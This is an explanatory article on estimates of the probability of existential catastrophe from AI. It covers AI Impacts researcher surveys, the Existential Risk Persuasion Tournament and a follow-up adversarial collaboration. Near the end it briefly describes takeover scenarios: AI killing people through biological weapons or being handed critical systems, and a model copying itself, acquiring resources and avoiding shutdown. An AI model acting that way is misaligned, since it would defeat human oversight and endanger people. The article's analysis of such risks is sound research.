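# Estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI: researcher surveys, forecasting tournaments and p(doom)

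## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and since the early 2010s a growing number of them have stated their estimates as percentages, which people in the field call p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, finds that experts' estimates span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100% and that there is no standard method for making them.

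In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report one of their own from 2012 and 2013, in which they asked for percentages. The mean answer for an "extremely bad" outcome, which they described as existential catastrophe, was 18%. Comparing that figure with an answer like "substantial" requires knowing what the percentage measures.

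### Degrees of belief

Most familiar risk figures come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed, and forecasters call those past cases a reference class. A similar method works for asteroids, because observers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use both examples to show what is missing for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but the two computer scientists argue that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory from which to deduce the odds,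 as there is in physics for an asteroid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which fits the risk into a model of economic growth, also finds no precedent or close analogy.

Humanity's long survival can't be used to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, extinction from natural causes is unlikely in the next hundred. But new technologies bring "threats we have no track record of surviving".

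A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, or credence, which measures how strongly a person expects the catastrophe given their evidence. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but there was still a risk in the sense that matters for a decision, because nobody could then rule it out. A credence can change without any change in the world. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked through the argument for AI catastrophe premise by premise, calls his own credences "unstable, subjective", and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that they had shifted in the year since he first made the report public.

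Bostrom points out that very low probability estimates are hard to justify because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is 5%. The overall probability is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. This is some 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million estimate must therefore be extremely sure of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a reasonable way to think, but they add that no model can be used to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for such error ends up with a guess.

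They conclude that such numbers are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and should not guide public policy, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the lack of objective probabilities as a matter of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to extract rough probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. A more modest defence of numbers is that words are worse. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases like "very unlikely" very differently. This is a good reason to state a number, but it doesn't show that the number is accurate.

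### Event, horizon and condition

The meaning of a figure such as "10%" depends on what outcome it refers to, by what date, and under what conditions. People who give such figures often leave at least one of these unspecified.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe most often refer to extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Extinction means the death of all humans or, in some studies, nearly all. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently and severely loses control of its future. Existential catastrophe includes both, along with any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as extinction over the same period. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that philosophers want the wider term because some outcomes that people survive could be about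 as bad as extinction. For example, a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or a war might reduce the survivors to subsistence with no recovery.

Similar definitions of existential catastrophe can cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, needed a precise definition for a study of people who disagree about AI. Jhrosenberg, writing for the study team in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, defines it as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", where collapse means world output under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a rich and populous world in which humans had lost all say over their future. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential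 risks*, Karger, an economist who led the institute's work, describes separate questions on extinction and on a milder event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Humanity could recover from the milder event, so its probability is a poor guide to the probability of existential catastrophe.

The label on an estimate can also change when others cite it. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the one in six as a probability of human extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe.

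The horizon is the period that the probability covers. One can compare figures with different horizons by assuming, for simplicity, that the risk is the same in every decade. If the chance of catastrophe in a decade is p, the chance of avoiding one for n decades is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe within that time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per decade, this gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% over a century. The result is less than the sum of the ten risks, 100%, because a catastrophe can happen only once. Similarly, 5% over a century is equivalent to about 0.5% per decade.

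| Figure as stated | Per decade, at a constant rate | Per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade | 10% | 65% |
| 10% by 2070, stated in 2022 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 10% over a century | 1.0% | 10% |
| 5% over a century | 0.5% | 5% |

Carlsmith puts the risk at more than 10% by 2070, while Ord puts it at 10% over a century. If the risk is the same every year, Carlsmith's annual rate is at least twice Ord's. That assumption is only for comparing the figures, and hardly anyone in the debate believes it. Someone who expects no dangerous system before 2040, for example, will put the risk for the 2030s near zero and concentrate it in the decades after.

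A disagreement can look quite different when the event and the time horizon both change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptical and concerned groups differed by roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe. When they were asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major declines in population and very low reported well-being, the sceptical group's median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because the event and the horizon changed together, it is unclear from these figures which change narrowed the gap more.

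The last blank is the condition. Many questions ask about catastrophe on the supposition that someone builds high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in the surveys by the research group AI Impacts means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An overall probability has to allow for the chance that nobody does:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI)

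Suppose a person gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, gives catastrophe a 20% chance by that date. Leaving aside harm from lesser systems, their overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 is 10%. Either figure could fairly be reported as their p(doom). Müller and Bostrom's 18% is conditional, like the 20% here. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked about its impact "in the long run", with no time limit. They also defined HLMI less demandingly, as able to do most human professions at the level of a typical human. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) nonetheless lists an 18% from an expert survey in the same short table as Ord's 10% for this century.

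That paper also points out that Ord's 10% already allows for serious efforts to make AI safe, and that the risk would probably be far higher without them. A low figure may therefore reflect confidence that people will work hard on the problem, so it would be a mistake to read it as a reason to stop. One can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming no human action, but a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human action and companies already try to make their products controllable. Some estimates also restrict the cause. Carlsmith counts only disasters that come from power-seeking AI systems and satisfy all the premises of his argument, so he calls his result a lower bound.

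### Median and mean

The method used to summarize a group's estimates can triple the result. If seven people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 65%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is the sum, 113, divided by seven, or about 16%. The two highest answers contribute 95 of those 113 points. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 65%, the mean would rise to 21% and the median would still be 5%.

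The mean answer about catastrophe tends to be higher than the median because answers can't go below zero but can go far above it. Müller and Bostrom found the same effect with dates. Their respondents' median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, since nobody could name a year in the past and the form accepted years up to 5000.

The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is the probability a person would assign if they trusted one respondent picked at random. It reflects the views of a worried minority, but it also depends more on who answers. Müller and Bostrom's 18% combines means of 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, 8% among highly cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses.

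### Why the outcome cannot grade the forecasts

People who disagree about an ordinary forecast can wait and see who was right. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score grades a single forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

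Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate requires many questions with known answers, but human extinction is a single question, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction in the coming decade and another gives 10%. If humanity survives, the first had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer who started out undecided between them would finish the decade at about 52 to 48. If the two repeated the same forecasts every decade, it would take more than three centuries of survival to build up odds of 20 to 1. If humanity dies out, the second person's forecast was closer. Bostrom writes that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since neither side could ever collect. If AI disempowered humanity without killing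 everyone, people could still check the forecasts, but it would be too late to act on the results.

A good record on other questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster estimates small probabilities accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events their expected Brier scores differ by at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different sets of events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events,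 the same reasoning gives tens of thousands of forecasts, which is still a very long record.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when human-level AI might arrive, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones. They add that AI researchers have subject knowledge and trained forecasters have forecasting skill, but that no evidence settles how much weight to give each group.

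Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests. The simplest is to check that a person's forecasts are consistent. Their probability of extinction by 2100, for example, should be at least as high as their probability of extinction by 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two more tests. In the first, experts nominate early-warning indicators, events that will or will not happen within a few years and that should go along with the distant outcome, and organisers score forecasters on those. In the second, called reciprocal scoring, organisers divide proven forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer, which gives feedback within days. If everyone expects the others to think hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. But the method measures agreement, so a belief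 that all the teams share will score well even if it is false. Karger and colleagues advise treating it warily, as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

These probabilities come from three main sources. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed large numbers of published AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. Many individuals, including scientists and the heads of AI companies, also publicly state their own p(doom).

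## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known finding is that the median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The survey questions were broader than extinction alone, and the answers depend a good deal on how AI Impacts asked them.

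### Who took part and how

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For the 2023 survey it added four more venues and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find. Of around 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. It also reports that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar views to the full sample, so the wider pool probably didn't change the results much.

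The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders, hoping that researchers with no strong opinion would answer too. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, explains these choices in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025.

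Most questions went to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, which let AI Impacts cover more topics without making the survey longer. It also wrote several versions of some questions and gave each person one version at random. If the groups answer differently, the difference is probably a framing effect, meaning that the wording or format caused it.

Grace wrote in the FAQ that the 2024 results were coming soon. AI Impacts' website now has the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. This probably refers to the 2024 survey, although the group's list of its surveys stops at 2023.

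### The risk questions

AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in two ways. In all three years it told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The 2022 survey added more direct questions, and each respondent received one of them. Respondents who received the general version estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version covered the same outcome, but only if caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The 2023 survey added a version that limited the general question to the next 100 years.

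| Question | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 answers of at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | not asked | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | not asked | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher than most of these medians. The mean for the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. For "extremely bad" outcomes, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%.

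In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. More than half of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

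### Answers that do not fit together

Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. Yet in both years the median was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group gives 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who saw the loss-of-control question. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, chance could produce a four-point gap. But if answers were consistent, the loss-of-control figure would be lower, because the general question includes that outcome. The 2022 respondents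 also gave higher answers to the loss-of-control question, though only about 150 people saw each version that year. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more likely than the general event that includes it.

The means also differ in an unexpected way. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when asked for a single probability. One would expect the first figure to be larger, because only it assumes that HLMI will exist and because "extremely bad" is the looser category. People may assign less probability to extreme outcomes when they have to divide a fixed total between good and bad ones.

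The largest inconsistency is about dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, but "full automation of labor" didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. The gap between the two dates was 69 years in 2023, 104 in 2022 and 75 in 2016.

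Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. They told respondents to assume uninterrupted scientific progress in the HLMI question but not in the one about full automation. And before asking about full automation, they had respondents estimate dates for four specific jobs and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. One suggestion in the discussion of *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that respondents took "task" to mean something bounded and self-contained, and thought that much of a real job lies outside such tasks.

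The 2047 date combines answers to two versions of the question, which gave different results. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's later reanalysis of the data. He released the code, so anyone can check what other methods would give.

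Any estimate of the risk this century also depends on when the respondent expects HLMI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when trivial changes in wording change the answers this much, even the group's combined answer to a single question is not an accurate guide.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If those who answered were more worried than those who did not, the results would exaggerate the profession's concern, a problem known as non-response bias. Scientific American's article raises the possibility that the survey leaned towards an alarmist view. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, which some invited researchers may have known.

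Grace agrees that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because of the subject, so the 5% median can't be explained by the participation of people who were already very worried about AI.

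In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few could have left when they reached the questions about risk. We can be less sure of this for 2022, when only 73% finished.

None of this shows what people who never opened the survey think. Someone who finds the subject silly may have both thought very little about it and deleted the email. Grace asked people who declined in 2024 to say why, but only 12 did. Two of them mentioned effects they expected such research to have, including drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

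The exact median is sensitive to non-response bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5%, and a difference of nine or ten points is plausible. The finding that a large minority of AI researchers see a substantial risk is much less sensitive to this bias. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, about a third of everyone invited would still have done so. Grace defends the surveys mainly on the basis of this finding, as evidence against the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

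The known demographic differences are modest and don't all point the same way. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely than average to take part, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

### Extinction or something else

The direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much probability respondents gave to each. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story even if some people survived. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the total. Some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster, and in her experience AI researchers express concern about those more often than about extinction.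 She also accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary of the results.

The "extremely bad" category is even vaguer, since it mentions extinction only as an example. Its median is close to those of the direct questions, perhaps because respondents had similar outcomes in mind, as Grace and colleagues tentatively suggest. Respondents may also have found 5% a convenient answer for any outcome that seems unlikely but serious. In either case, the headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity reported a figure that was not an estimate for extinction alone.

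### Whether 5% means 5%

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. The main evidence is an experiment with college-educated members of the public that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. They gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of participants asked in the usual form. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

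Grace's FAQ offers several replies. A person who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding can't explain 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny numbers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. If the lower figures were what people believe on reflection, these respondents should have given lower answers, because they would already have come across other small risks. As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect.

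The argument about rounding is convincing, but the experiment suggests that a blank percentage box may also lead people to pick familiar answers such as 1, 5 or 10%, whatever their underlying view. The "1 in X" format may lead them to answer too low, since the lightning example gives them a very small number to start from. Karger and colleagues changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change affected the answers, or which answers are closer to what people believe. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less easily swayed. The next AI Impacts survey could test this by giving a random subset of respondents the "1 in X" version.

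### What other surveys of researchers found

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, used the same five outcomes as the AI Impacts surveys. It went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and about 20% responded, a slightly higher rate than AI Impacts achieved in 2022 or 2023. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with the AI Impacts median of 5%, so surveys of similar groups don't always produce the same result.

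Other researchers have not asked for probabilities. In a 2022 survey of people who published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This result is hard to convert into a probability, because a person could call either a 1% or a 30% chance plausible.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as people with special access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In mid-2024 they asked a larger group an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment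 (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Some answers fell into more than one category, so at most 8.4% named any of the three.

This finding is compatible with a 5% median. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe in the long run may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern. Of 11 possible problems over the next thirty years, they rated false information the most concerning, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the London results show that existential risk is the main worry of very few researchers, which readers of only the 5% headlines might not have guessed.

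The London survey was larger but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace gives the rate as 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses analysed from 99,516 invitations. Counting only people who finished, the rate was about 5% for the London survey and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The London team also did not pay participants, and it surveyed a wider population that included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields.

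Opinion may have shifted since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, and neither measures the probability respondents assign to catastrophe, so the comparison is only a rough sign of growing concern.

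## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-ups

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. For four months, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years) and experts on particular risks made forecasts and debated them. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked its respondents for quick answers and gave them no chance to discuss the questions.

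The tournament had 169 participants, but accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

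### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after comparing reasons. In the third stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams debated again. In the last stage, these teams read other teams' written summaries and made final revisions. The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

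The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve within a few years. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and were scored on how close they came. The organisers did not reward the accuracy of participants' own forecasts for 2100. They also gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better.

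### What the participants predicted

The XPT defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (29 or 30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
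| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 15 specialists in existential risk in general were more worried still, with a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100.

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by that date was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was nearly six times as high. In both groups, the median for extinction was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the median for catastrophe, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

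For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People sometimes confuse these totals with the AI figures. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger recalled the 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction from AI.

The gap between the two groups' estimates of total extinction risk is too large to be explained by chance differences between small samples. A reader of the institute's announcement calculated that the top of the 95% confidence interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and three times for domain experts. Given medians of 1% and 6%, the superforecasters' interval must lie below the experts', with about 2% as the dividing point. These intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median, though, and individuals differed far more. Superforecasters'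 answers on extinction from AI by 2100 spanned many orders of magnitude, and some entered exactly zero.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was only 0.38%.

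Months of argument did little to bring the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that such complicated topics could be discussed well in comment threads.

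### Selection and incentives

People who already worry about a risk are more likely to become experts on it, and perhaps more likely to join a tournament about it. The organisers looked for participants on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Their notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited readers to register by answering questions about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who finished were unusually committed.

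Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Specialist knowledge of AI can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so this pattern suggests that something more general influenced the forecasts, possibly a sense that the world is fragile.

Selection into the tournament is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The AI Impacts surveys covered a much wider group of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. That outcome is broader than extinction, but the figure isn't evidence that ordinary AI researchers share the superforecasters' view. Selection also doesn't show which group is right, since people may have entered the field because they found the arguments for the risk convincing.

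Weak incentives are another possible cause. If nobody will check a forecast for 2100, participants may put in less effort or use the number to express a general attitude. The reciprocal scores provide a partial test, because they identify the people who best understood what others thought. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts.

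That is a weak reason to trust the lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues' opinions.

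### Knowledge of AI

Superforecasters are generalists, and most knew less about AI than the specialists did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety research may raise concern, or people who are already worried may choose to read about it. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

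Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the risk of extinction even when both assumed that advanced AI would arrive, so the superforecasters' lower estimates weren't due only to doubts that it would arrive soon. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. With the horizon extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the two groups disagreed especially about the first few decades after AGI arrived.

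In their written arguments, sceptical participants said that people in remote places would be hard to kill, that humans would resist, and that people would probably refuse to give AI control of critical systems. Others replied that AI might have many ways to kill people, including biological weapons and technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand over critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient.

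### An attempt to find the crux

The institute wanted to know whether the groups would converge if they had more time and better conditions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the groups' medians don't represent any wider population.

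The participants read background material and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

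By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is fairly strong evidence that the sceptics' low estimates weren't due to unfamiliarity with the case for concern. More time might still have helped, but Karger told 80,000 Hours that nothing suggested people would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

The main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Participants proposed events that might happen by 2030 and said how their estimates would change if each one did or did not happen. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic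 and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

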